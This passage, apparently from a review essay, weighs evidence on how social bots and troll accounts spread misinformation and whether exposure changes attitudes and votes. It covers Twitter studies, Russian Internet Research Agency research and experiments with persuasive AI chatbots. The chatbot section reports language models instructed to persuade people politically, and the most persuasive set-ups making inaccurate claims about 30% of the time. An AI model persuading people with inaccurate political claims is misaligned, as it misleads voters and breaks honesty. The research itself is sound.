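The cognitive dissonance rule has even less to do with the reader's psychology. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs or acting against them, and the researchers extend it to being at odds with the people around you. A bot feels no such discomfort, and a reader who sees only its latest tweet won't know that it has changed sides. A simpler explanation for the extra retweets is that, after the change, the bot agrees with most of the accounts it interacts with, and people tend to retweet what they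 agree with. This trigger had the largest positive result, but the thesis doesn't report checking it against human judgement.

The other rules are also unreliable. The annotators agreed about confirmation triggers in only a third of tweets. The program matched the final labels about 63% of the time on average, not much better than a coin toss if each trigger is a yes-or-no question. Ng acknowledges that an author's intention cannot be observed directly.

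The finding that bots used more triggers is partly circular. Researchers often identify bots by their frequent retweeting, and the availability rule looks for repeated retweeting. Copying the same text is also typical of automation. Errors in the bot labels could therefore exaggerate the difference, because a person who retweets a lot is more likely both to be labeled a bot and to meet the rule. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2025) criticizes biases and hyped results in social bot research more generally.

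Likes and retweets are also a poor measure of success because they don't show belief, and some may come from other bots. When someone likes a retweet, Twitter adds the like to the original post, so a bot that mainly retweets can look unsuccessful even if it helps the original author, which may be its operator's goal. The study therefore can't show whether repetition is effective, since it did not measure whether people who kept seeing a claim came to believe it.

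### Inflammatory posts in the Catalan referendum

An operator who wants to spread anger has to choose what bots post and also get it in front of people. In *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (2018), Massimo Stella, Emilio Ferrara and Manlio De Domenico studied nearly 4 million tweets by almost a million users around the referendum on Catalan independence on 1 October 2017. They divided users into supporters and opponents of independence and used a classifier to label bots.

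The bots were mostly at the edges of the network, but they targeted influential people on both sides. They sent violent content to supporters of independence in particular. About the network as a whole, *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* reports that 19% of interactions were from bots to humans. It found an even higher level of bot activity around the climate movement Extinction Rebellion.

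The study is good evidence that accounts labelled as bots sent inflammatory messages to prominent users, but weaker evidence that anyone planned to inflame them. Police used force against voters on the day of the referendum, so a bot that only reposted the news would have spread violent content, and supporters of independence would have been a natural audience for it. The data also can't show how many recipients read the messages or became angrier because of them.

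Other studies don't find that bots are consistently more emotional than people. *Social Bots’ Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies* cites an analysis of 7.7 million tweets about India's 2014 election, in which bots expressed less polarised sentiment than humans and were less likely to change their stance. The finding on stance also conflicts with descriptions of bots switching sides to join the majority.

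Ng concludes in her thesis that bots and humans use similar levels of moral and emotional language, but her detailed results are more mixed. Bots used more abusive terms and expletives in every event she examined. Humans generally used more emotional language overall, but bots used more in the 2020 American and 2019 Canadian elections. She interprets this as a deliberate attempt to polarise voters, but two elections are too few to establish a pattern, and establishing a motive would require stronger evidence still.

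Even the results for positive language are inconsistent. The thesis reports that humans use more of it, whereas Ng and Carley (2025), in *A global comparison of social media bot and human characteristics*, report that bots do. Because the thesis credits its comparison to that same paper, at least one of the descriptions must be wrong or refer to a different measure.

The similarity between the language of bots and human users is less surprising given that, as Ng notes, bots mostly share misinformation instead of creating it. When a bot retweets an angry person, a word count includes that person's angry words in the bot's total. The relevant question is then whether bots choose angrier posts than human users do, and comparing average language can't settle this if the two groups discuss different topics.

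*Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites research in which anger about the coronavirus spread from bots to humans in the United States. This order suggests that the bots influenced people, but doesn't prove it. Bots often react to news faster than people do, so if both were responding to the same event, the bots' anger could come first without influencing anyone.

### Exploiting a bias without intending to

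A bot can exploit a bias its operator has never heard of. Repetition is the easiest thing to automate, and a simple program that reposts a link every hour may make the link's claim seem more familiar. A program that retweets whatever is popular under a hashtag will tend to pick up emotional posts, because people have already shared them. It will also seem to change its stance when opinion under the hashtag changes.

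A trigger reveals little about a bot's purpose. An earthquake warning bot can have four of the eight triggers even though its operator only wants to warn people. It uses the same template for every alert (illusory truth), names the government's seismological agency (authority), attaches a map (affect), and may well use two negative words such as "danger" and "damage" (negativity).

The topic can have the same effect. In a later analysis of bots' tweets about the war in Ukraine, Ng found negativity triggers in about 61% of tweets and affect triggers in 54%. But she had collected the tweets by searching for phrases such as "Russian invasion" and "Russian military", and it would be hard to write about an invasion without negative words, whatever the writer's motive.

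Operators can also exploit biases through trial and error. If they try 100 messages, keep the ten with the most engagement and write new versions of those, their messages may become angrier over time even if they never intended to provoke anger. They are responsible for the result, but angrier messages don't show that they understood the psychology behind them.

Evidence that an emotional slant was deliberate has to come from the operators, because a count of negative words can't show intent. The prompts left in articles on DC Weekly and the Storm-1516 sites, for example, show that somebody wanted a certain slant, but not that it worked.

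## How much bots add to the spread of false stories

To measure how much bots add to the spread of a false story, researchers have to compare how widely it was shared with how widely it would have been shared without bots, but nobody can directly observe what would have happened without them. Two large studies of Twitter from 2018 approached this problem differently. One concluded that bots play a key role in spreading dubious articles, while the other concluded that false news spreads further than true news because of people.

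### Bots and low-credibility articles

Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2018), in *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots*, tracked 120 low-credibility sources, which are sites that fact-checkers or news organisations list as routinely publishing false or misleading stories. They collected 389,569 articles from these sites between mid-May 2016 and the end of March 2017, along with all 13.6 million public tweets that linked to them. Reviewers checked two samples of 50 articles and could verify fewer than 15%. The list included satire such as The Onion, but excluding it did not change the results for the most popular articles.

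To estimate how much of this activity came from bots, the researchers randomly chose 1,000 accounts that had shared at least one of the articles. They obtained Botometer scores for 915 of them and counted accounts scoring above 0.5 as likely bots. According to an appendix to the 2017 draft by Shao and colleagues, 54 likely bots (6% of the accounts) posted 3,587 of the sample's 11,656 tweets linking to low-credibility articles (31%). That is about 66 tweets per likely bot and nine per other account. Among 961 of the most active sharers on Twitter, 33% were likely bots.

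The 6% and 31% thus come from 54 accounts, not from a classification of every account that posted the 13.6 million tweets. Some of the 54 may also have belonged to people whom Botometer mistook for bots. The researchers checked that Botometer wasn't simply giving higher scores to more active accounts, but this check doesn't rule out other kinds of error.

Among the accounts that shared a popular article, likely bots were most common in the first few seconds after it appeared on Twitter. Shao and colleagues suggest that this early support exposes more people to the article and helps it go viral. However, software that posts every new article from a site will always be early, even if nobody reads its posts. The analysis also covered only the 1,000 most popular articles, so it can't show how many others received the same early support but didn't spread.

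Accounts with high bot scores also tended to mention users with many followers. One account mentioned Donald Trump in 19 tweets, all linking to the same false story about millions of votes by illegal immigrants. The researchers found no signs that bots gave false locations to target swing states.

People did most of the retweeting, and they retweeted likely bots "almost as much" as other humans. Shao and colleagues infer that people don't distinguish bots from humans. That may be true, but the comparison is based only on retweets. Researchers would have to show people the same post from a bot and from a person to test this properly.

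### Two tests of whether bots made people share

In the first of two further attempts to connect bot activity with human sharing, Shao and colleagues compared the number of tweets by likely bots and likely humans for each article. Articles with more bot tweets had disproportionately more human tweets. For example, if an article with *B* bot tweets had *B*^1.5 human tweets, an article with 4 bot tweets would have 8 human tweets, and one with 100 bot tweets would have 1,000. Human tweets would increase 125-fold when bot tweets increased 25-fold. For articles by fact-checking organisations, the two grew in proportion. The researchers take the difference as a sign that bots prompt a disproportionate amount of human sharing.

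The same pattern would appear if an appealing story attracted people first and bots then picked up whatever was popular. In the example, the bots' share of tweets falls from 33% for the smaller story to 9% for the larger one. Shao and colleagues did find that bots had a lower share for more popular articles, as one would expect if human enthusiasm drove the spread of the biggest stories. Total tweet counts can't show which group influenced the other.

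For the second test, the team mapped who had retweeted whom among 227,363 accounts before the 2016 election. They deleted accounts one at a time, starting with those with the highest bot scores, and counted how many articles and retweets remained. They concluded that disconnecting "a small percentage of accounts" could virtually eliminate links to low-credibility articles.

Deleting the roughly 10% of accounts on the map that were most likely to be bots, nearly 23,000 accounts, worked well for reducing the total number of retweets. If 6% of the accounts on the map were likely bots, as in the random sample, Botometer would have rated about 9,000 of the deleted accounts as human. Deleting the accounts that others retweeted most was more effective, and those accounts were unlikely to be bots.

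Deleting accounts from a map also assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way without them. If a bot posts a link and 50 people retweet it, the test removes all 50 retweets, even though some of those people might have found the article elsewhere. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* notes that smaller accounts may share enough to keep misinformation spreading after a platform removes the large ones.

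The test can also understate what bots do. Twitter's data link every retweet to the original post, so if a bot retweets a person and 50 of the bot's followers pass the post on, the map links all 50 retweets directly to the person. Deleting the bot then removes only its own retweet.

### False news with and without bots

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral compared claims that fact-checkers had found true with claims they had found false. They searched Twitter for replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, then traced the tweet each reply answered and all its retweets. They call an original tweet and its retweets a cascade. Their data covered about 126,000 cascades from 2006 to 2017, involving about 3 million people.

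The top 1% of false cascades routinely involved between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true ones rarely involved more than 1,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. These figures count only people who shared the claims, so many more would have seen them. False claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted, even after the researchers controlled for account age, number of followers and other differences between the accounts that posted them.

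Novelty may be part of the explanation. False claims differed more than true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. The researchers don't claim to have shown that novelty caused the retweets.

The researchers removed every account that an early version of Botometer identified as a bot before running their analysis. When they put the bots back, true and false claims both spread faster, by about the same amount. False claims also still spread more than true ones when the researchers dropped all cascades started by bots, including any human retweets, and when they used a second bot detector. Deb Roy told a reporter that he was "somewhat surprised to see bots didn't play a starring role", according to Mother Jones' *Twitter Users Spread Fake News Farther and Faster Than the Truth* (2018).

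Fact-checkers might choose unusual claims, so three students checked another 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had covered. False claims spread faster than true ones in these cascades too.

This is strong evidence that bots don't explain why false news spreads more than true news, but they could still add a lot to the spread of false news. Suppose that, without bots, a false claim would get 1,700 retweets and a true one 1,000. If bots increase both by 30%, they get 2,210 and 1,300. The false claim still gets 70% more retweets than the true one, so bots explain none of that percentage gap, even though they added 510 retweets to the false claim.

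### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The studies use different material and answer different questions.

| | Shao and colleagues | Vosoughi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Material** | Articles from 120 low-credibility sites, most of which nobody had fact-checked | Claims that fact-checkers had examined |
| **Period** | May 2016 to March 2017 | 2006 to 2017 |
| **Comparison** | Articles by fact-checking organisations | True claims |
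| **Question** | What role do bots play in spreading dubious articles? | Why does false news spread further than true news? |

Both teams used versions of Botometer, so the choice of bot detector is unlikely to explain why their results differ, and Botometer's errors could have affected both results.

Shao and colleagues found that bots promoted low-credibility articles much more than fact-checks, but few operators have a reason to promote fact-checks. The finding therefore doesn't show that bots favour false news over true news in general. Mainstream news organisations also use automated accounts, and the researchers acknowledge that the use of bots to promote reliable news needs more study.

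Vosoughi and colleagues included a tweet only if somebody had replied with a link to a fact-check, which excludes bot posts that nobody noticed. Shao and colleagues counted every tweet that linked to a low-credibility site, no matter how few people saw it. Bots can therefore look more important in Shao and colleagues' data even if most of the bots' tweets had no readers.

The other difference concerns retweets. Vosoughi and colleagues removed all detected bots in their main analysis, not just those that started cascades, so Shao and colleagues are only partly right to object that it ignored bots that reshare links first posted by humans. But if a bot's retweet led a person to retweet the same post, the person's retweet could stay in the data after the bot was removed. Neither study measured this indirect effect, which may be the most important effect bots have.

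The main findings are compatible, because bots can post a large share of dubious links and speed up their spread while people's preferences give false news an advantage over true news. The claim that removing likely bots would almost eliminate low-credibility articles is much less certain, because it depends on the deletion test.

### Who the heaviest spreaders are

Later studies have found that many of the accounts that spread the most misinformation belong to real, often well-known people. In *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2022) ranked 47,012 accounts that had posted links to low-credibility sources in January and February 2020. They then used a 10% sample of public tweets to measure how many retweets each account's links received over the next eight months.

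One of the best ways to predict which accounts would spread the most low-credibility content was to rank them by *h*-index, a measure normally used for scholars' citations. An account has an *h*-index of 100 if it has posted at least 100 low-credibility links that each received at least 100 retweets. The top ten accounts by this measure received 34.6% of all retweets of low-credibility links over the following eight months. Ranking accounts by bot score was the worst method. Even after the researchers removed more than 2,000 of the most bot-like accounts, most of the low-credibility content remained.

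The two deletion tests removed different posts, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. DeVerna and colleagues deleted only the posts that an account had originated and other people's retweets of them, so removing a bot that only retweets would change nothing in their test. In the earlier test, Shao and colleagues also deleted the removed account's own retweets. The later result suggests that bots rarely originate popular misinformation, but it doesn't show how much they help to circulate it.

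DeVerna and colleagues examined 250 of the top accounts. About half of those that were still active and could be classified were political, including Donald Trump Jr.'s account and the official accounts of both main American parties. Others belonged to the television presenter Sean Hannity and Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccination organisation chaired by Robert F. Kennedy Jr. But 128 accounts had disappeared, mostly because Twitter had suspended them, and those may have included more bots.

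Kennedy's own account was even more prominent in the debate about coronavirus vaccines. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) found that his tweets received 13.4% of all retweets of low-credibility vaccine content.

Less famous people can also spread a lot of misinformation. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) studied 664,391 registered American voters from August to November 2020. Just 2,107 of them, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the group's links to fake news sites. The average age of these "supersharers" was 58, and 59% were women and 64% were registered Republicans. About 5% of the voters followed at least one of them, and supersharers supplied almost a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower.

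The researchers estimated that no more than 7.1% of the supersharers were bots. The supersharers' posting times and software looked much like other users', and about three quarters of their tweets were retweets, so they most likely spent a lot of time retweeting by hand. A high volume of tweets is therefore poor evidence that an account is automated.

However, the study can't show what share of all fake news came from bots. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues built their group by matching Twitter accounts to voter records by full name and location, which would leave out most bots with invented identities. Shao and colleagues, who did not limit their data this way, found a much higher share of likely bots among the most active accounts, though two thirds of those accounts still appeared to be human.

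### Newer data and other platforms

Bulat and Hilbert (2025), in *Quantifying Bot Impact*, investigated whether bots make a political discussion more or less predictable. They collected about 395,000 tweets about the first Democratic presidential debate of 2019 and used software to score each one for anger, fear, sadness, joy and disgust. They divided the tweets into runs of 3,000 and calculated two quantities for each emotion:

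- **Predictive complexity** is how much information about past patterns someone needs to make the best possible forecast of what comes next.
- **Entropy rate** is the uncertainty that remains even with that information.

A sequence that alternates between A and B has one bit of complexity and no remaining uncertainty, because a forecaster needs to know only the last letter to predict the next. A series of fair coin tosses has no pattern to learn and one bit of uncertainty per toss.

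More bot activity was associated with both higher complexity and more remaining uncertainty. Bulat and Hilbert sometimes describe this as an impact of bots, but a heated moment in the debate could have both attracted bots and made people's emotions less predictable. Their 650 sequences come from about 130 runs of tweets, each scored for five emotions, so they provide less independent evidence than 650 separate runs would. The study also didn't separate true claims from false ones, so it provides little evidence about how much bots spread misinformation.

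The findings from Twitter may apply better to some platforms than to others. Bluesky closely resembles Twitter, so bots could prompt people to repost in the same way. TikTok relies more on its own recommendations, which fake engagement might influence even if nobody reposts a bot's posts. On Telegram, people subscribe to channels, and the automated accounts exposed in occupied Ukraine were active in channels that already had readers. A bot's share of reposts would be a poor measure of how much it helps false stories spread on TikTok or Telegram.

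Most recent work on these platforms hasn't measured how much bots increase sharing by people. The NATO centre's purchases of fake engagement in 2025, for example, don't show how much human sharing the engagement caused. The Matryoshka videos on X are more informative, because their lack of reposts suggests that the bots prompted very little human sharing.

### Experiments and sudden removals

Researchers can test whether bots cause human sharing by running bots themselves. In *Evidence of Complex Contagion of Information in Social Media* (2017), Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues ran 39 Twitter bots that gathered about 25,000 followers in total. When someone followed one bot, the others tried to get that person to follow them too. The bots then promoted eight new hashtags, including #getyourflushot and one about a rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco.

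The researchers compared two explanations of when people retweet. In simple contagion, every sighting of a message has the same independent chance of leading to a retweet. If *q* is the chance that a person sees a particular post and *ρ* is the chance that they retweet after seeing it, the chance of a retweet after *N* posts is

1 − (1 − *ρq*)^*N*.

With *q* at 20% and *ρ* at 1%, ten posts give a chance of about 2%, whether they come from one bot or ten. In complex contagion, the chance depends instead on how many different accounts a person sees the message from, and it rises steeply around a threshold number of accounts.

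Complex contagion fitted the data better for every value of *q* the researchers tried. This suggests that a group of bots can achieve more than one bot that posts as often as the whole group, and casts doubt on the assumption in Truong and colleagues' simulation that every exposure has the same effect. But Mønsted and colleagues did not randomly assign how many bots each person followed, and someone who follows six strangers may already be more willing to retweet than someone who follows one.

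Because the hashtags were new, the experiment is good evidence that bots can get people to start sharing. It doesn't show how much bots add to the spread of a false story that is already circulating, and the messages were mostly friendly or useful.

Real users don't always respond to bots. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, accounts that appeared to be people or bots gave Reddit users symbolic awards. The awards did not make recipients more active or increase the impact of their posts. When a bot explained that the award came from a lottery, the award could reduce both activity and impact. However, one award is a much weaker stimulus than a sustained campaign.

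Without an experiment, researchers can compare people who interacted with bots to similar people who did not. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) made this comparison among users discussing protests. Interacting with bots that imitated grassroots political support raised people's tweeting activity, while interacting with other bots lowered it. Matching similar people makes the groups more alike, but it can't rule out unrecorded differences, such as an already growing interest in politics.

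Sudden mass removals of accounts offer another kind of evidence. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts that spread misinformation, though it did not choose them for being bots. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, followed more than 500,000 users and found that misinformation also declined among people who had followed the removed accounts. Northeastern University's *Banning Twitter users reduced misinformation and improved discourse after Jan. 6* reports that sharing of links to false information fell by about 50%. The researchers can't say how much of this the removals caused, because the attack itself changed what people discussed and many other spreaders of misinformation left Twitter afterwards.

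A longer study of vaccine tweets, *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. It covered more than 400 million tweets from February 2020 to December 2022. After the January 2021 removals, the targeted accounts became less active, but the tweets that remained got more retweets per follower and linked to less reliable sites. Communities sceptical of vaccines produced about 25% of the tweets before Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation and about 60% by the end of 2022. The vaccine rollout happened at the same time, so Broniatowski and colleagues do not claim that the removals caused these changes. But their results are a good reason to doubt any calculation that deletes accounts from a network and assumes that everyone else will behave as before.

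Removing only bots would be more useful for measuring amplification, especially if some stories lost much more bot support than others. Researchers could then compare how human sharing changed for the stories that lost more bot support and those that lost less.

A platform could get a clearer answer from an experiment. For a randomly chosen half of new articles, it would hide all posts and reposts by suspected bots and ignore their engagement when ranking. It would then compare how often people shared the articles in each half. Randomizing articles works better than randomizing users, because users in one group would pass stories to users in the other. The result would still depend on how accurately the platform detects bots. If it missed many bots, the experiment would underestimate their effect. If it mistook very active people for bots, the measured effect of bots would include some of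 those people's influence.

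## Whether exposure changes attitudes and votes

A false story can reach millions of people without changing how any of them vote. For a fake account's post to affect an election, it has to appear in people's feeds, and they have to read it and change their minds. The change has to last until polling day and alter whom they vote for or whether they vote. This has to happen to enough people in places where the result is close. Researchers have much better evidence for some of these steps than for others.

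| Link | Best available evidence |
|---|---|
| The post appears in a person's feed | Posts by the accounts that about 1,500 American Twitter users followed in 2016 |
| The person reads it | Almost none outside the platforms |
| It changes an attitude | Repeated surveys of Twitter users, and experiments with AI chatbots |
| The change lasts | Follow-up surveys in the chatbot experiments, up to ten months later |
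| It changes a vote or another action | One survey of reported votes, and experiments with petitions and donations |
| Enough votes change to alter the result | Comparisons of estimated effects with winning margins |

The two main surveys of Twitter users concern the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm. People ran most of its accounts, so the surveys are direct evidence about false identities but only indirect evidence about social bots.

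### Russian posts in American feeds in 2016

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) draws on a survey of 1,496 people who had shared their Twitter account names. The polling firm YouGov surveyed them in three rounds between April and late October 2016, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected every post that the accounts these people followed made in the eight months before the election, about 1.2 billion in all, and looked for accounts that Twitter later identified as part of foreign influence campaigns.

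Eady and colleagues estimate that the Russian campaign could have reached 32 million Americans on Twitter, based on the share of respondents with at least one Russian post in their feeds. But 1% of respondents received 70% of the Russian posts, and 10% received 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, respondents received an average of 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median number of Russian posts was zero. Most of the Russian posts appeared in respondents' feeds because ordinary accounts had retweeted them, not because respondents followed a troll.

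Strong Republicans received about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. The campaign therefore mostly reached people who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump.

One per cent of 1,496 is only 15 people, so the exact degree of concentration is uncertain. The link with party is more certain because it also appeared in an analysis that gave less weight to the heaviest recipients and adjusted for differences in age, income and Twitter use.

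Respondents gave their views on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and their general ideology. They also said where they thought Trump and Hillary Clinton stood, which let the researchers measure how polarised the candidates seemed. The researchers tested whether people who received more Russian posts changed their answers more between April and October, and found no meaningful relationship. The estimates averaged about 0.05 standard deviations for people's own positions and 0.06 for perceived polarisation.

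The results for voting were similar. Trump's estimated vote was 0.18 percentage points lower than in a modeled scenario in which nobody received Russian posts, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. A broader measure, which also counted people who abandoned their candidate for a third party or didn't vote, showed no benefit to Trump either.

### Interactions with Russian trolls in 2017

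Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, studied a later period and closer contact with the accounts. They surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week, in October 2017 and again in November. Twitter gave them the identities of 4,256 Internet Research Agency accounts, so they could see which respondents had liked, retweeted or followed one of these accounts, or had a friend who mentioned one.

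They measured six outcomes:

- how warmly people felt towards the other party
- whether they would mind having its supporters as relatives, friends or colleagues
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their views on ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

Interacting with trolls had no significant effect on any of the six outcomes. The people most likely to interact with trolls already followed mostly political accounts from their own side, were very interested in politics and used Twitter often. Even among those who did interact with trolls, these interactions made up only about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

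The main comparison was between 1,106 people who had never interacted with a troll and just 44 who first did so between the two surveys. As a rough guide, a simple comparison of groups this size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a modest effect. A larger test, with 213 people who had interacted with trolls at some point between early 2016 and early 2018, also found no effect, even among people with three or more interactions. However, this test covered only self-described ideology.

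The October and November surveys came from an earlier experiment that tested a bot directly. The researchers paid some participants to follow a Twitter bot that retweeted politicians and other prominent people from the opposing party. In a 2018 paper, they reported that Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative. A bot can therefore change attitudes when people have a reason to read it, though here the change went against the bot's message.

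### How much the null results rule out

Neither team could randomly assign people to receive Russian propaganda, so those who received it differed from those who didn't. Both teams reduced this problem by comparing each person's later answers with their earlier ones, which removes the influence of fixed characteristics such as upbringing but can't remove every bias. For example, a Republican who already agreed with Trump on everything in April had no room to move closer to him by October, so a persuasive campaign aimed at such people would look ineffective. Eady and colleagues point out that most of the exposure was incidental and that three ways of measuring it gave the same result, but they don't present their estimates as proof of cause and effect.

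For all but one of 18 outcomes on issues, ideology and polarisation, the study could also rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That excludes a dramatic change in opinion, but not a small one. In a field experiment that the study cites, targeted adverts changed people's positions by only about 0.01 standard deviations. The study therefore can't show that Russian posts were less effective than ordinary political advertising.

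The voting estimate suggests that the Twitter accounts alone are unlikely to have decided the election. At the top of its range, 0.78% of Twitter users switched to Trump, but only about 21% of American adults used Twitter. If Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else and nobody outside Twitter changed their vote, the switchers would make up about 0.16% of all voters. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them would change by about 0.33 percentage points, less than half of Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin. This calculation assumes that the effect was the same in every state and that the estimate is unbiased.

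The researchers also couldn't tell which posts people read. If users scrolled past most of the Russian posts, the results show that putting posts in feeds achieved little, but reading them might still have had an effect.

The Russian campaign could have influenced voters in ways that neither study measured. The studies did not cover Facebook, which estimated that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years. They also did not test whether trolls influenced voters indirectly by changing what journalists covered. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, which damaged trust in the election.

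### The case that Russia helped to elect Trump

Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the best-known argument for a decisive effect. She concludes in *Cyberwar* (2018) that Russian help probably, though not certainly, elected Trump. She summarises her reasoning in *How Russian Hackers and Trolls Exploited U.S. Media in 2016* (2019).

Jamieson begins by noting that up to one in eight voters were undecided as election day approached, and that Clinton would have won if just 78,000 votes had shifted to her in three states. Earlier research has found that people give more weight to subjects that dominate the news, and that a candidate who receives more negative coverage than an opponent tends to lose support. Jamieson argues that Russia created such an imbalance in coverage in the final month.

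Much of Jamieson's argument concerns stolen emails. On the afternoon of 7 October 2016, American officials blamed Russia for hacking. About an hour later, *The Washington Post* published a recording of Trump boasting about grabbing women. Less than half an hour after that, WikiLeaks released the first emails that Russian hackers had stolen from Clinton's campaign chairman, John Podesta. Reports on the emails displaced the officials' warning and gave the press a Clinton story to set against the recording. Jamieson notes that coverage of Clinton became more negative between that day and 28 October, when the FBI director revealed that the bureau had reopened its investigation of Clinton's emails.

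The hacked emails are the most convincing part of the argument, because major news organisations carried them to a huge audience and the two Twitter studies did not test their effect. But if the emails did change the result, that would be evidence of the power of hacking and the press, and not much evidence of the power of fake accounts, which only helped to publicise the emails.

The argument about trolls relies more on whom they targeted. Some of their posts encouraged evangelical Christians and veterans to vote. Others urged black Americans to stay at home, or urged Bernie Sanders's supporters to vote for the Green candidate, Jill Stein. Of the 28 troll adverts that each appeared more than 10,000 times on Facebook in November 2016, 27 targeted black users. A national sample of 1,496 Twitter users would contain too few black voters in any one state to show whether such adverts reduced turnout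 there.

The trolls' targeting shows their aims but not whether they achieved them. Jamieson cites a post about veterans that "engaged 737,178 users", but this number is the sum of likes, reactions and comments, so it can count the same person more than once. Another of her examples, a troll's tweet about the death of Seth Rich, a Democratic staff member, dates from May 2017, six months after the election.

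The small margin also supports her case less than it seems to. Trump's leads in the three states totaled 78,000 votes, so Clinton would have won if about 39,000 of his voters, split across those states in the right numbers, had switched to her. A small Russian effect could have decided the election, but so could a small effect from advertising, the recording or the FBI investigation. The margin shows how large an effect had to be to change the result, but researchers need separate evidence that Russia's effect was that large.

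The New York Journal of Books' review of *Cyberwar* describes an opposing view, that conditions before the campaign largely explain the vote and events during it moved the popular vote by only about a third of a percentage point. This doesn't refute Jamieson either, because that is a net figure, and a larger effect in Trump's favour could have cancelled out a similar effect against him.

### Troll activity, polls and betting odds

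In *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (2019), Damian Ruck and colleagues found that Trump tended to rise in the polls about a week after retweets of the agency's troll accounts increased. About 25,000 extra retweets predicted a gain of one percentage point. The polls didn't predict later retweets, which makes it less likely that the trolls were simply following public opinion.

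But a third factor could explain both the retweets and the poll gains. If something good for Trump happened on a Monday, his supporters could retweet friendly accounts that evening, but the change would take days to appear in polls. The size of the relationship is also a reason for doubt. One per cent of the electorate was well over a million voters, so each retweet would have had to win over more than 50 of them, even though strong Republicans received most of the posts.

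*Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* uses a better comparison. Trolls post less on Russian public holidays, whose dates are unrelated to American politics. If Trump's odds changed on those days, American news would be a less likely explanation. But a campaign contains few Russian holidays, so chance events could affect the result. The odds also measure what bettors expect rather than how people intend to vote. The study cites a working paper in which Twitter users changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after the agency's bots contacted them, though the working paper describes these findings as correlational.

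### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

Experiments with AI chatbots give much stronger evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive AI. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. The conversations averaged nine minutes. The typical set-up moved agreement by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and for GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

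Telling the models to concentrate on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. Adapting the arguments to each person added less than half a point on average. About 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive set-ups were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. However, telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims.

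*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested the same approach on support for candidates. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that favoured Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so real campaigns may not get the same results.

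*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who had strong incentives to win. The table shows how far each group moved opinions on British policy issues, relative to a conversation about something else.

| Persuader | Change in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
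| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | About 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | About 13.9 |

The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short, slow replies, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. A social media bot usually has to write short posts too, so it would lose much of this advantage. But even the restricted AI was as persuasive as a coached debater, as long as people kept talking to it.

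Most of the change had faded when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A campaign that wanted to affect votes would therefore have to reach people shortly before the election or contact them repeatedly.

Persuasion can also change behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. They found no evidence that the AI's effects on attitudes were related to its effects on behaviour. Researchers therefore can't use how much a chatbot changes people's opinions to estimate how many votes it would win, and signing a petition during a study takes much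 less effort than voting.

### Eight weeks of hints against one open argument

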